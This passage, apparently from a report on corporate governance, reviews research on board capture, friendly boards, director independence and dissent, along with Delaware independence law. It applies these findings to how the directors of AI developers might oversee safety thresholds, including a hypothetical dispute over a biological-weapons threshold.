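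Pugliese and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive. Some studies described passive boards dominated by the chief executive, while others found that boards had influenced research spending, innovation or expansion abroad. The studies also defined involvement differently. Some looked at whether directors helped set the company's mission and long-term targets, others at whether the board's make-up predicted particular outcomes, and many early articles barely defined involvement. Even a clear finding that directors influence strategy would not show whether they criticise it, because a director can contribute to a plan without objecting to any of it.

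### Why the toughest board may learn least

Directors depend on management for most of what they know, so it matters whom management confides in. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models that choice mathematically. In the model, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice from the board but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. The paper calls a board "friendly" if it is reluctant to intervene, whether or not its members like the chief executive.

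In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) represent the company's decision as a number, y. The best choice for shareholders is ε, a number between 0 and 1, and they lose (y − ε)² if the company chooses anything else. The chief executive prefers ε − g, so g measures how far his wishes differ from the shareholders'. He also places a value b on keeping control of the decision.

1. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth investigating and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the directors find out for themselves. If they don't, and he keeps quiet, they don't know where to look and can't discover ε.
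2. The board chooses how hard to monitor. Its effort, π, is the probability that it takes over the decision. Monitoring costs the directors π²/(2I), where I is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, so a more independent board finds it cheaper to intervene.
3. If the board takes over, it makes the decision. Otherwise the chief executive decides after hearing its advice.

The directors know that he will use their advice for his own ends, so they give it only in rough terms. It still reduces his uncertainty about ε from a variance of 1/12 to a smaller figure, σ². Working backwards from the last step, Adams and Ferreira show that an informed board monitors with effort I(σ² + g²) and an uninformed one with effort Ig². By sharing what he knows, the chief executive therefore raises the chance of losing control by Iσ². He shares everything if

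1/12 − σ² ≥ Iσ²(b − σ²)

and nothing otherwise. The left side is the value of better advice. The right side is the expected loss of control, less a small gain because an informed board makes better decisions when it does take over. When b is larger than σ², he stops talking once the board's independence passes

I′ = (1/12 − σ²) / (σ²(b − σ²)).

For example, if g = 0.05 and b = 10, σ² is about 0.016 and I′ is about 0.42. The chief executive tells a board with that level of independence everything, and the shareholders' expected loss is about 0.018. If they appoint a fully independent board and the chief executive tells it nothing, their expected loss is about 0.086.

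The same example shows why the result carries over only partly to safety. The friendly board takes control less than 1% of the time, so nearly all of its advantage comes from giving better advice, whereas a safety committee exists largely to stop things. The result also requires a chief executive who values control very highly, because if b is below about 4.2 he would confide even in a fully independent board. Both figures depend partly on how Adams and Ferreira scale the cost of monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how often real boards should intervene.

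Adams and Ferreira favor friendly boards only when the chief executive cares moderately about control. If he cares little, shareholders can have a fully independent board and lose no information. If he cares so much that he would confide only in a board that hardly ever intervened, shareholders may do better with a fully independent board that has to find things out for itself. The range in which a friendly board is better widens when the chief executive is usually the only one who knows what is going on. Directors of AI developers are probably close to that situation, because staff run most of the tests.

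In a simpler calculation with invented numbers, disclosure is a matter of degree. A board deals with a problem only if it hears about the problem and then acts.

| Board | Chance that it hears of trouble | Chance that it then acts | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| In between | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Hostile | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Hostile, but receives test results directly | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

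The friendly board usually hears of problems but usually lets them pass, while the hostile board would act on them but seldom hears of them. The board in between does better than both because management still tells it about most problems. If it heard of fewer than about 51% of them, it would do worse than either. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive switches from full disclosure to none, so a board that was only slightly too tough would learn nothing from him.

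In the last row, the board no longer has to choose between being informed and being tough, because staff send it the results whatever the chief executive thinks of its attitude. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that the American rules that followed the accounting fraud at Enron should make friendliness less important, because they give directors more hard information. Greater independence without better access, however, may not improve governance. They also assume that punishing a chief executive who withholds information doesn't work, because part-time directors may not know what they should have received. A director who took part in the design would at least have known to ask about the missing test with biologists.

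Executives may confide in such a director because they expect her to defend the threshold and so see little risk in telling her about its problems. In that case, she hears more because of the same attachment that makes her a weaker critic.

### Separating advice from monitoring

In some countries, companies have two boards, one for management and one for supervision. Adams and Ferreira extend their model to a version of this system in which one board only advises and the other only monitors. The chief executive then tells the advisers everything, and shareholders want the monitors to be fully independent because tough monitoring no longer puts advice at risk. This assumes that the advisers don't pass on what they hear. A chief executive who values control enough to fear the monitors tells them nothing, so the monitors intervene less than they would if they knew more.

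They suggest that an audit committee can play a similar monitoring role within a single board, but warn that it may start to act as an adviser if managers consult its members about other matters. A safety committee would face the same difficulty if staff regularly asked one of its members for help with thresholds. Staff would probably speak more freely to her as an adviser than as someone who might stop their next release.

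*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) models a board of fixed size with two kinds of director. Monitors try to uncover what the chief executive already knows, and advisers look for relevant facts he does not know. Replacing advisers with monitors makes the board more likely to learn his private information but less likely to discover anything new. On a safety committee, monitors might find an unfavourable result in the company's files. Advisers might notice that the company had never tested trained biologists, so the files could not show what such a test would find.

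A board made up mostly of monitors has fewer ideas of its own, so it gains less from making decisions itself and is more willing to leave them to the chief executive. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that a chief executive whose aims differ sharply from the shareholders' may therefore want more monitors than the shareholders would choose, accepting closer checks to keep control of decisions. If executives at an AI developer reason the same way, they might welcome directors who check every step of the testing procedure but resist any who want to discuss where the thresholds should be.

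This result assumes that the time directors spend monitoring leaves them less time to find new information. A company could weaken that trade-off by giving its directors staff or more hours. Both models' conclusions depend on assumptions about how executives and directors behave, and real companies may differ from the models in ways that matter.

### Ties, monitoring and performance

Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors. He found that social ties between them could increase the board's involvement and improve the company's performance, because chief executives with such ties sought and received advice more often. This supports the claim that trust leads chief executives to consult their directors, but giving advice is not the same as objecting. *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, a study of dismissals, found that chief executives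 who belong to the same social networks as some of their directors are less likely to lose their jobs after poor performance. The same friendship could plausibly make a director a better adviser and also make her less willing to vote against the chief executive.

Ties to other executives seem to work differently. *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports research finding that boards whose directors had such ties were more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor performance. The researchers infer that these directors learned things about the company that helped them judge its chief executive. The ties were more valuable where outsiders found the company hard to understand, and where the connected directors had more influence on the board. At an AI developer, a director who knows the head of testing well might hear about a dropped test without waiting for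 the chief executive to mention it, but she might also go easy on the head of testing.

Companies can also ask their independent directors to do too much monitoring. In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006. They found that boards monitored better when most of their independent directors served on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards were quicker to replace a chief executive after weak results, paid less excess compensation, and oversaw more reliable accounts.

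The same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They also invested less in research and obtained lower-quality patents. Their value was lower, as measured by Tobin's q (roughly, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets), and the loss in value was greater at companies that needed more advice. Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who feels watched and unsupported avoids risky projects. AI developers need a lot of advice, so they appear to have more to lose from intense monitoring than most companies.

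But a safety committee might want some of the effects that the study treats as drawbacks. A board that made executives more cautious about releasing models could lower the company's value and still protect the public. The study's warning about time and trust carries over best. Directors who spend their hours on compliance may have few left for asking whether a threshold makes sense, and executives may stop asking for their opinion. Faleye and colleagues measured committee workloads, not how hostile or well informed the directors were.

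Cause and effect are also hard to separate in studies like these. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, point out that companies choose their boards in response to the problems they face. A company with worse results than another may have a larger board because its business is more difficult, and shrinking the board might make things worse. Similarly, companies with troubled prospects may give their directors a heavy load of monitoring work, and successful chief executives may find it easier to attract directors who become their friends.

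### What happens in the boardroom

Many directors describe their work as something close to running the company. In a survey by Ada Demb and Friedrich Neubauer, cited by Adams and colleagues, 75% of directors said they set strategy, policy and overall direction, while only 45% mentioned overseeing top management. Few of the directors surveyed were American.

Board minutes give a different impression. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, each for one year between 2007 and 2009. The 4,758 pages cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The researchers coded each of 2,459 items by hand, recording, among other things, whether the board chose between alternatives, asked for more information, changed the proposal or voted against the chief executive.

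About 67% of the items concerned supervision. Management presented a single option in 99% of cases. The boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%. Initiatives ranged from altering a few details of a lease to writing a new policy. The paper gives the share of decisions in which a board wholly or partly disagreed with the chief executive as 2.5% in one place and 3.3% in another. In 63% of meetings, the board requested information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's position at least once. Meetings covered about six items on average, which helps explain why most included at least one of these events even though each was rare.

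The low rate of disagreement could mean that directors deferred to management, or that executives learned what the board would accept and changed their proposals beforehand. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not see what happened outside the meetings, including conversations in which an executive might have withdrawn a plan before anyone voted on it. At least two of the boards forced out a chief executive without any public sign that they had done so. A lack of public conflict is therefore poor evidence that a board never challenges management.

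These directors were government appointees who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and few of their decisions resembled a choice about dangerous model capabilities. The researchers argue that the boards were otherwise similar in size and make-up to those of listed companies. If directors of AI developers also see one option at a time, a newcomer asked to approve a threshold will probably not see the stricter wording that staff rejected. A director who was present earlier has seen the alternatives, which is perhaps the best practical argument for involving directors early.

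### Questions, evidence and ownership

A director can get much of the benefit of early involvement by asking questions and leaving the drafting to staff. Suppose she asks, while the framework is still a draft, why the test covers only novices. She learns about the missing test with biologists without committing herself to anything. If she also writes the threshold, she understands the wording somewhat better, but she now shares responsibility for it. She should still be careful when asking questions, because staff may treat them as instructions. If they rewrite the threshold to suit her and she then praises the result, she has unintentionally become one of its authors.

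Timing matters less if directors can see the underlying evidence. A summary might report that the model "did not meaningfully help novices", whereas the test records show how many people took part, how long they had and which trials staff excluded. A director who reads those records can question the conclusion without having helped to reach it. She needs the expertise to understand them and enough time to read them carefully, since she could easily miss the one result that matters in a few hundred pages of logs. Staff might also record less if they expect directors to read everything. But direct access to the records probably makes a director better able to challenge a framework than a place on the drafting group would, because she depends less on management's trust and has no work of her own to defend.

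A director or outside expert who gives advice once can more easily change her mind than one who remains responsible for the policy. A virologist who spends a month on the threshold and then leaves has little reason to defend it two years later. But she may be gone when the scientist complains, and the company may have forgotten why it took her advice. A director who stays can explain the decision, though the survey by Khanin and colleagues gives some reason to expect that she will also think well of the threshold.

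Continuing ownership is most likely to do harm in a review after an accident. In the opening case nobody has been hurt, and what the director remembers about the missing test could be the most useful thing the board hears. The other directors need to hear it before she gives her opinion of the threshold, because they are likely to defer to her.

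## How can management capture directors who designed nothing?

Suppose the committee hearing the scientist's complaint includes a retired hospital executive. He joined the board after it adopted the framework, so he had no part in writing it. He reads the scientist's memo and thinks the biological threshold is probably too lax. At the meeting, the chief executive says the testing staff have looked into it and are comfortable with the threshold. The retired executive says nothing, and the committee moves on.

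Board capture occurs when a board formally oversees management but in practice defers to it. This differs from the authorship problem, in which a director who designed a threshold may sincerely think it is sound because her attachment to it has affected her judgement. More evidence might persuade her. A captured director may already accept the evidence that a framework is poor and still vote for it. Replacing the designer with a newcomer removes her attachment to the wording, but the newcomer may owe his seat to the chief executive.

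Management can capture directors without bribery or bad faith. It can gain influence through their appointment, the information they receive, their social ties, their pay, and what happens to them when they object. Most of the evidence concerns how boards of listed companies treat their chief executives, so applying it to safety frameworks is largely inference, except where a developer's own documents or press reports cover the point.

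### Who chose the directors

Shareholders elect directors, but they usually vote for a list of candidates that the chief executive has at least approved. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach showed in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) how this could weaken a board even if every director acts sensibly. Adams and colleagues set out the steps of their model:

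1. The company does well or badly under its chief executive, and the directors revise their opinion of his ability.
2. They either replace him or bargain with him over his pay and the make-up of the board.
3. The directors decide whether to pay for more information about his ability. The more independent of him they are, the more willing they are to do so.
4. They keep or replace him on the strength of what they learn, and the company then earns more if the person in charge is more able.

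The third step can only hurt a chief executive who has done well, because he will keep his job unless someone looks further and finds a reason to replace him. He therefore wants less inquisitive directors, and he can bargain for them because few possible replacements look as good as he does.

A board concedes more on independence than on pay because it thinks its current level of independence is about right, and a small move away from an optimum does little harm. Suppose that a change of d in independence makes the directors worse off by 10d² units, while each unit of extra pay makes them worse off by one unit. If the chief executive values a change of 0.1 in independence as much as a pay rise of 0.5 units, the directors will prefer to give up the independence, because they lose only 0.1 units instead of 0.5.

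The model has one round of bargaining, but a successful chief executive may bargain many times. Once new directors arrive, the board may come to see its new make-up as about right, so the next change of 0.1 will seem as small a loss as the last. Five such changes would add up to a loss of 0.5 units if each board judges its own concession, but 2.5 units by the original board's standards.

Some evidence fits the model. Among the studies that Adams and colleagues review, Boone and colleagues (2007) found less independent boards where chief executives had served longer or owned more shares. Baker and Gompers (2003) found the predicted pattern for other measures of bargaining power, but no significant link with the chief executive's tenure.

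In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call a director co-opted if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office. The share of co-opted directors on a board averaged 0.47 in their data on listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share weakened the link between poor performance and a chief executive's forced departure by about two thirds. Chief executives' pay and companies' capital spending also rose with co-option. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those who had joined earlier appeared to monitor more strictly.

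These measures are rough. Coles and colleagues did not know who had proposed each director, and they counted a departure as forced whenever the chief executive was under 60. Co-option also rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and many stay because they are good at the job. The results were similar after the researchers removed the part of co-option explained by length of service. They also studied stock-exchange rules from 2002 that forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. Because the new directors joined under the sitting chief executive, rules meant to strengthen boards also increased co-option. The results broadly held in this test too.

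This measure is automatically at its maximum when a company's founder still runs it. Every other director of Meta joined after Mark Zuckerberg became chief executive, because he has held the job since he founded the company. The same is true of Anthropic's outside directors, but a trust elects some of them, so when they joined is weak evidence of whom they owe their seats to.

The bargaining model has a more worrying implication for safety. An AI developer's chief executive proves his worth mainly through better AI models and higher revenue, and he could use that success to secure a board that asks fewer questions about thresholds. No study has tested this. But OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and he returned within days, which suggests that such executives can be very hard to replace.

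### What directors have time to learn

A retired executive on the board may owe the chief executive nothing and still be unable to contradict him. *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), by Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar, Ruth Aguilera and Joel Andrus, considers whether even qualified and motivated directors can continuously monitor management. It examines almost 300 articles and identifies ten barriers. Some concern the individual director, such as the demands of other jobs and how little those jobs resemble the company's business. Others concern the board, including how seldom it meets, its habit of deferring to the chief executive, and his power over its agenda. The last two are the company's size and complexity.

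Boivie and colleagues use General Electric as their example in FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016). In 2015 the company had revenues of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees, and part-time directors who attended 13 board meetings. Conversable Economist's *Corporate boards stop expecting the impossible* (2016) quotes their suggestion that some companies may be "too big to monitor". Boivie and colleagues think that governance failures often come from such barriers to oversight rather than from lazy directors. Their review collects reasons why monitoring might fail but does not measure how much each one matters.

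OpenAI and Anthropic have far fewer employees than General Electric had, so size should be less of a problem, but the technical difficulty is probably greater. A hospital executive can form a view about an acquisition but may have no idea whether 40 participants are enough to test whether a model helps people develop biological weapons. The developers' own documents show that their staff run many of the tests, and many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated did not provide for internal audit. It is a fairly safe inference that most outside directors could not check the results by themselves.

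Developers may also leave directors little time to review safety test results. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, after allowing months for earlier ones. The time its directors had to review the results is not public, but they couldn't start until the tests finished.

Boivie and colleagues are more hopeful about short bursts of attention, such as when a board replaces a chief executive or considers an acquisition. A major release could get similar attention if it happened once or twice a year. Directors would find it much harder to concentrate like that on a new model every few weeks, or to notice that staff have interpreted a threshold a little more loosely each time.

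### Social ties and silence

Many outside directors are senior executives at other companies, where they expect their own boards to respect their judgement. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) used interviews and a large survey to study directors who had broken this custom by taking part in changes that limited management's control at one company, such as reducing the chief executive's power over board decisions. On their other boards, these directors were invited to fewer informal meetings, and colleagues asked for their advice less often and were less likely to build on their comments. Westphal and Khanna called this social distancing, and found that it deterred directors from supporting similar changes later.

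The penalty therefore came from people at other companies, who had lost nothing through the change. Some of these directors may have been difficult colleagues, and a survey can't completely separate reactions to their votes from reactions to their manners. Pressure from large investors did not seem to help. Westphal and Stern (2006), in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, note that it may even have strengthened the sanctions, as executives banded together.

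Deference also seems to help people become directors. Westphal and Stern surveyed managers at large American companies and found that those who flattered their chief executive, agreed with his opinions and did him favours were more likely to get seats on other boards where he had connections. Managers from ethnic minorities or without an elite education needed to do more of this to have the same chance. A board could therefore recruit people from more varied backgrounds and still end up with members who got there by being agreeable.

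Directors can also stay silent because they misread one another. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others support it. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, applied the idea to companies with poor results. They surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized public companies, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Directors tended to underestimate how much their colleagues shared their concerns about strategy. They kept those concerns to themselves, and the company was more likely to persist with the strategy.

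An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the safety committee has five members, and there is a 60% chance that each of the retired executive's four colleagues privately has the same doubts about the threshold as he does. He will speak only if he expects at least two of them to agree, which would give him a majority. If their doubts are independent, the chance that at least two agree is about 82%. But if he thinks each colleague has only a 20% chance of agreeing, he will put that chance at about 18% and keep quiet, and the other four may be making the same calculation.

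One person's objection can sometimes lead others to speak up. The *Review* describes a group called PEERS that was considering something unlawful until one board member objected, and several others quickly said they were uncomfortable too. But the conflict that followed also marked the start of the group's demise, so the others may have had some reason to stay quiet.

The evidence on social pressure is old, and American boards have changed. *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment* (Ciciora, 2016) reports research that linked shared directorships to managers' continuing control of companies, but only through 2006. Chu and Davis (2016) found that in the 2000s companies came to prefer directors with fewer connections, and the "inner circle" of people who linked most large boards disappeared. A director who annoys one chief executive today may therefore have less to fear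 from other chief executives.

AI developers may have a smaller circle of their own. The founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI employees partly documents it, but nobody has published evidence of social distancing among the developers' directors. Social distancing could also favour caution. Many people in this community care a great deal about safety, and they might be more likely to avoid a director who let a dangerous model through than one who delayed a safe one. Westphal and Zajac give some reason to think such norms can reverse. In *Defections from the Inner Circle*, they argue that directors who run companies elsewhere usually protect a fellow chief executive, but may support stricter control once their own boards have imposed it on them.

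### Pay and shares

Fees give directors a reason to keep their seats, and shares give them a reason to want the company's value to rise. Large American companies typically pay directors both. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) cites an average of 55% cash and 45% equity.

Generous directors' fees may be a sign that directors and executives are looking after each other. Ivan Brick, Oded Palmon and John Wald reported in 2006 that American companies that paid their chief executives unusually well, given the companies' size and other characteristics, tended to pay their directors unusually well too. These companies later performed worse, which the researchers took as a possible sign of cronyism. A company that is hard to run might also have to pay both its chief executive and its directors more, but that alone would not explain why it later performed worse.

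Share ownership creates a different problem for safety. Investors generally like directors to own shares, because a director with his own money at stake may object to waste or excessive pay. But shareholders bear much of the cost of a delayed release, while the benefits of a stricter biological threshold go mostly to people who own no shares in the company. Giving a director more equity could therefore make him less likely to challenge a lax threshold, even as it makes him more likely to challenge an acquisition.

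Even directors who own no shares depend for information on staff who may own many. At OpenAI, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. No study shows that such holdings change what staff tell directors. But if the value of a tester's shares depends on the next release, she may lean towards the more reassuring of two fair readings of a result.

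### What happens to directors who object

Directors who remove a chief executive seem to damage their own careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports on a Swiss study of listed American companies in the S&P 1500. Directors involved in a forced departure were more likely to leave the market for board seats altogether. Those who stayed typically lost seats within five years, mostly at the company that had dismissed its chief executive. Any new seats tended to be at smaller and less prestigious companies.

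Some of this could be a penalty for letting the company get into trouble, since boards seldom dismiss chief executives who are doing well. Removing someone is also far more drastic than questioning a threshold. But even a mild objection carries some risk if most of the board disagrees. In a 1998 model by Warther, which Adams and colleagues describe, each director privately receives a signal about management's ability. A director who reveals a bad signal may lose his seat if he is in the minority, so directors may keep bad signals to themselves and leave the board less informed than it could be.

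Ordinary dissent is hard to study because few companies publish how their directors vote. China is an exception because its listed companies must disclose independent directors' objections. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016) used Chinese voting records from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors who considered the same proposal on the same board. Directors with more reason to worry about their careers and reputations were more likely to dissent. Dissenters eventually gained more outside board seats and faced a lower risk of punishment by regulators.

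Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, who also studied Chinese companies, found that loyalty or fear may delay dissent. Independent directors were more likely to object after the chair who appointed them had left the board. Objections also tended to come in the 60 days before the chair or the director left, when a director had less to lose.

The Chinese rewards and the American penalties for dissent may both be real. Investors, lenders and regulators can reward a dissenter only if they know about him. If the vote is private, only the managers he opposed and the colleagues he embarrassed know. Chinese regulators can also sanction independent directors personally, so an objection on the record protects directors there in a way it might not elsewhere.

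Resignations are easier to see because American rules require listed companies to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about operations, policies or practices. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen collected such public disputes and found that many involved conflicts between managers' and shareholders' interests, while others concerned strategy, finance or how the board worked. A director who wants to leave quietly can give another reason, so the known cases are probably the most bitter.

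AI developers rarely publish their directors' votes, and the disclosure rule doesn't apply to privately held companies. If directors are rewarded for dissent because it becomes public, those at AI developers face the risks of objecting without most of the rewards. Directors can also lose money by staying silent. Adams and colleagues report that Enron's directors paid investors $13 million of their own money after its accounting scandal, and WorldCom's paid $18 million. But those payments came after enormous frauds had been exposed. A director who accepts a lax threshold may never face any consequences unless somebody uses the model to do serious harm.

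### When deference is reasonable

The chief executive may also be right about the scientist's complaint. His staff have worked on the tests for years, and the retired executive has read one memo. A director who overruled specialists whenever he had doubts would often make the framework worse.

Suppose that the retired executive starts with no view either way, and that his own judgement of a threshold is right 70% of the time. When a threshold is sound, management says so 90% of the time. When it is too lax, management wrongly calls it sound only 10% of the time. If he thinks the threshold is too lax and management says it is sound, the chance that he is right is

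(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

The director should usually believe management, although a one-in-five chance of a bad threshold for biological weapons might still justify another test. Suppose instead that management knows just as much but wants to release the model, and would call a lax threshold sound 60% of the time. The chance that he is right to doubt the threshold then rises to about 61%. He is more likely to be right than wrong whenever management would call a lax threshold sound more than about 39% of the time, so he needs to judge how readily managers would admit to a problem as well as how much they know.

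In the model in *Biased Boards*, shareholders choose how far directors should lean towards the wishes of a chief executive who wants to invest more than is good for the company. As in Adams and Ferreira's friendly-board model, shareholders can benefit from a sympathetic board, in this case when the chief executive has very accurate information and directors can't commit in advance to how they will respond to it. If his information is poor, or if directors can make that commitment, shareholders may do better with directors who lean against him, because such directors work harder to find things out for themselves.

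A safety framework is supposed to be a commitment of roughly this kind, since it ties test results to required safeguards, which would suggest that a developer with a precise framework has less need of sympathetic directors. But the commitment in the model works because the board chooses responses that leave an executive nothing to gain by hiding bad news, and then sticks to them. A framework constrains managers much less if they can amend it or decide for themselves what a word like "severe" means.

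A captured board and a sensibly deferential one may vote the same way, so we can't tell them apart from voting records alone. The findings on co-option provide some evidence that directors don't defer only because managers know more. If they did, it should matter less whether a director joined before or after the chief executive. Later arrivals have less experience of the company, which could explain part of the difference. But Coles and colleagues found similar results when they gave more weight to longer-serving co-opted directors, who ought to know the company better.

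The retired executive could test his deference by asking which test results would have led the staff to recommend a stricter threshold. If management would have called the threshold sound whatever the test results, its assurance is no evidence that the threshold is sound, and he has only his own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

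## What does "independent" mean, and does it predict challenge?

The retired hospital executive would almost certainly count as an independent director, and so would the director who wrote the biological threshold. She has never worked for the company, has no relatives there, and earns only director's fees from it. Stock exchanges and courts look mainly for these kinds of ties because they are the usual reasons a director would favour managers.

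### The stock exchanges' tests

Companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange must normally have a majority of independent directors. Each board decides which of its members qualify, but it can't count anyone as independent who has a tie listed in the table.

| Tie | Nasdaq | New York Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Worked for the company in the past three years | The same |
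| Pay, apart from directors' fees | More than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years | The same |
| Family | A close relative was an executive officer of the company in the past three years | The same |
| Business dealings | Is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that traded with the company, if payments in this or any of the past three years exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more | Is an employee of another company that traded with this one, if payments in any of the past three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is more |
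| Audit | Is a partner of the outside auditor, or worked on the company's audit in the past three years | Much the same |

A director with none of these ties counts as independent only if the board also concludes that she has no other relationship that would compromise her judgement. The New York exchange has indicated that consulting, banking and charitable relationships may matter, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* Neither exchange disqualifies a director merely for owning a lot of shares.

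These limits allow ties that could matter in a small field. Suppose a developer gives money every year to an AI safety research nonprofit with revenue of $10 million. Nasdaq applies its limit on business dealings to charities too, so the nonprofit's chief executive could join the developer's board as an independent director if each year's gift was $500,000 or less. The limit would not apply to a researcher on the nonprofit's staff, even if the gift paid her salary. The board could still decide that either of them was too dependent on the developer's money, but it would be judging its own candidate.

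A company is "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company can opt out of the requirements for a majority of independent directors and for independent pay and nominations committees, but its audit committee must still be independent. Meta has told investors that it is a controlled company, and the exemption is also relevant to Anthropic, where a trust can elect most of the board. Neither exchange requires a safety committee, so a company that follows every rule can still appoint anyone it likes to one.

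### How Delaware courts judge independence

Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ask whether a particular director could judge a particular matter fairly. The question often arises when a shareholder wants to sue executives on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first ask the board to bring the case, unless there is good reason to doubt that enough directors could consider the request impartially.

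In *Beam ex rel. Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, Inc. v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a claim that Martha Stewart had harmed her media company by illegally selling shares in another business. Stewart held more than 94% of the votes. She and her chief operating officer could not judge the claim impartially, so the shareholder needed to cast doubt on the independence of only one of the other four directors. One of them, Darla Moore, had attended a wedding reception with Stewart, appeared in a magazine article about their close friendship, and replaced another of Stewart's friends on the board. The court held that these ties did not cast enough doubt on Moore's independence without facts suggesting that she would rather risk her reputation than the relationship.

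The Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Sandys Ex Rel. Zynga Inc. v. Pincus* (2016), where the majority doubted the independence of three directors. A shareholder claimed that Mark Pincus, who controlled the games company Zynga, and other insiders had sold $236.7 million of shares while they knew of bad news that the public did not. One director, Ellen Siminoff, and her husband owned an aeroplane with Pincus. The majority reasoned that few people share an aeroplane and that those who do must cooperate closely, so the two families were probably very good friends. The other two directors were venture capitalists whose firm owned about 9% of Zynga and had invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. Zynga's board had already decided that these two were not independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the majority gave that decision some weight.

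In both cases, the judges decided only whether the shareholders had alleged enough for their lawsuits to go ahead, so neither ruling established whether any director was biased. The shareholder in the Zynga case nearly lost because he had done so little research on the directors.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to question the independence of directors at listed companies. Many people saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, once a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's criteria, a court must presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and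 particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Showing that someone with a stake in the transaction nominated her or voted for her is not enough.

The amendments remain in force. On 27 February 2026 the state's Supreme Court rejected constitutional challenges to the law's protections for conflicted transactions and to its retroactive effect. The Court of Chancery, a lower court, first applied the heightened presumption on 15 June, in a dispute over a share award to the founder of Fidelity National Financial, an insurance company. The judge found that shared board seats, investments and business ties with the founder were not significant enough to overcome the presumption (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*). Courts still strictly review whether the pay directors award themselves is fair (Sidley, *Heightened Means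 Heightened*).

A listed developer's board can therefore largely settle whether a director is legally independent by applying the exchange's checklist. The presumption doesn't cover companies without listed shares, so a court would judge their directors' independence under the older case law.

### Ties that the tests leave out

Neither exchange disqualifies a director for having written a safety framework, recommended one to the board, or defended it in public. A director who worked beside the framework's main author for ten years can still qualify as independent if she left the company more than three years ago. It also makes no difference if the two studied under the same professor and have agreed about AI risk ever since.

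The Delaware statute on conflicts of interest covers transactions, such as a company buying property from a director who sits on its board. A board that leaves a safety threshold alone has not entered into a transaction, so the statute does not apply to a director who helped set that threshold. Her authorship might otherwise count as a material interest, which the statute defines as a benefit that could impair a director's objectivity, including "the avoidance of a detriment". Admitting in public that she set the threshold in the wrong place is arguably a detriment. The statute's disclosure rule is still useful here. If a company wants disinterested directors' approval to protect a conflicted deal from challenge, those directors must know what part their conflicted colleague played in starting or negotiating it, but the rule does not exclude her because of that involvement.

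In the Stewart case, the judges counted a director's reputation as a reason to trust her, since she would be foolish to risk it for a friend. That makes sense when the wrongdoing is someone else's, but a director who wrote a safety threshold may reject the scientist's complaint to protect her reputation.

Delaware judges have counted shared academic ties against directors' independence at least once. In 2003 the Court of Chancery found that members of a committee at Oracle, a software company, were too closely tied to Stanford University, given the financial support that Oracle and its managers had provided to Stanford. Oracle had set up the committee to decide whether to drop a lawsuit against some of its directors. But as the Delaware Supreme Court explained the following year, such a committee has to prove its own independence, whereas ordinary directors are presumed independent. The connection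 also involved money, so the case doesn't show how a judge would treat people who merely share a way of thinking.

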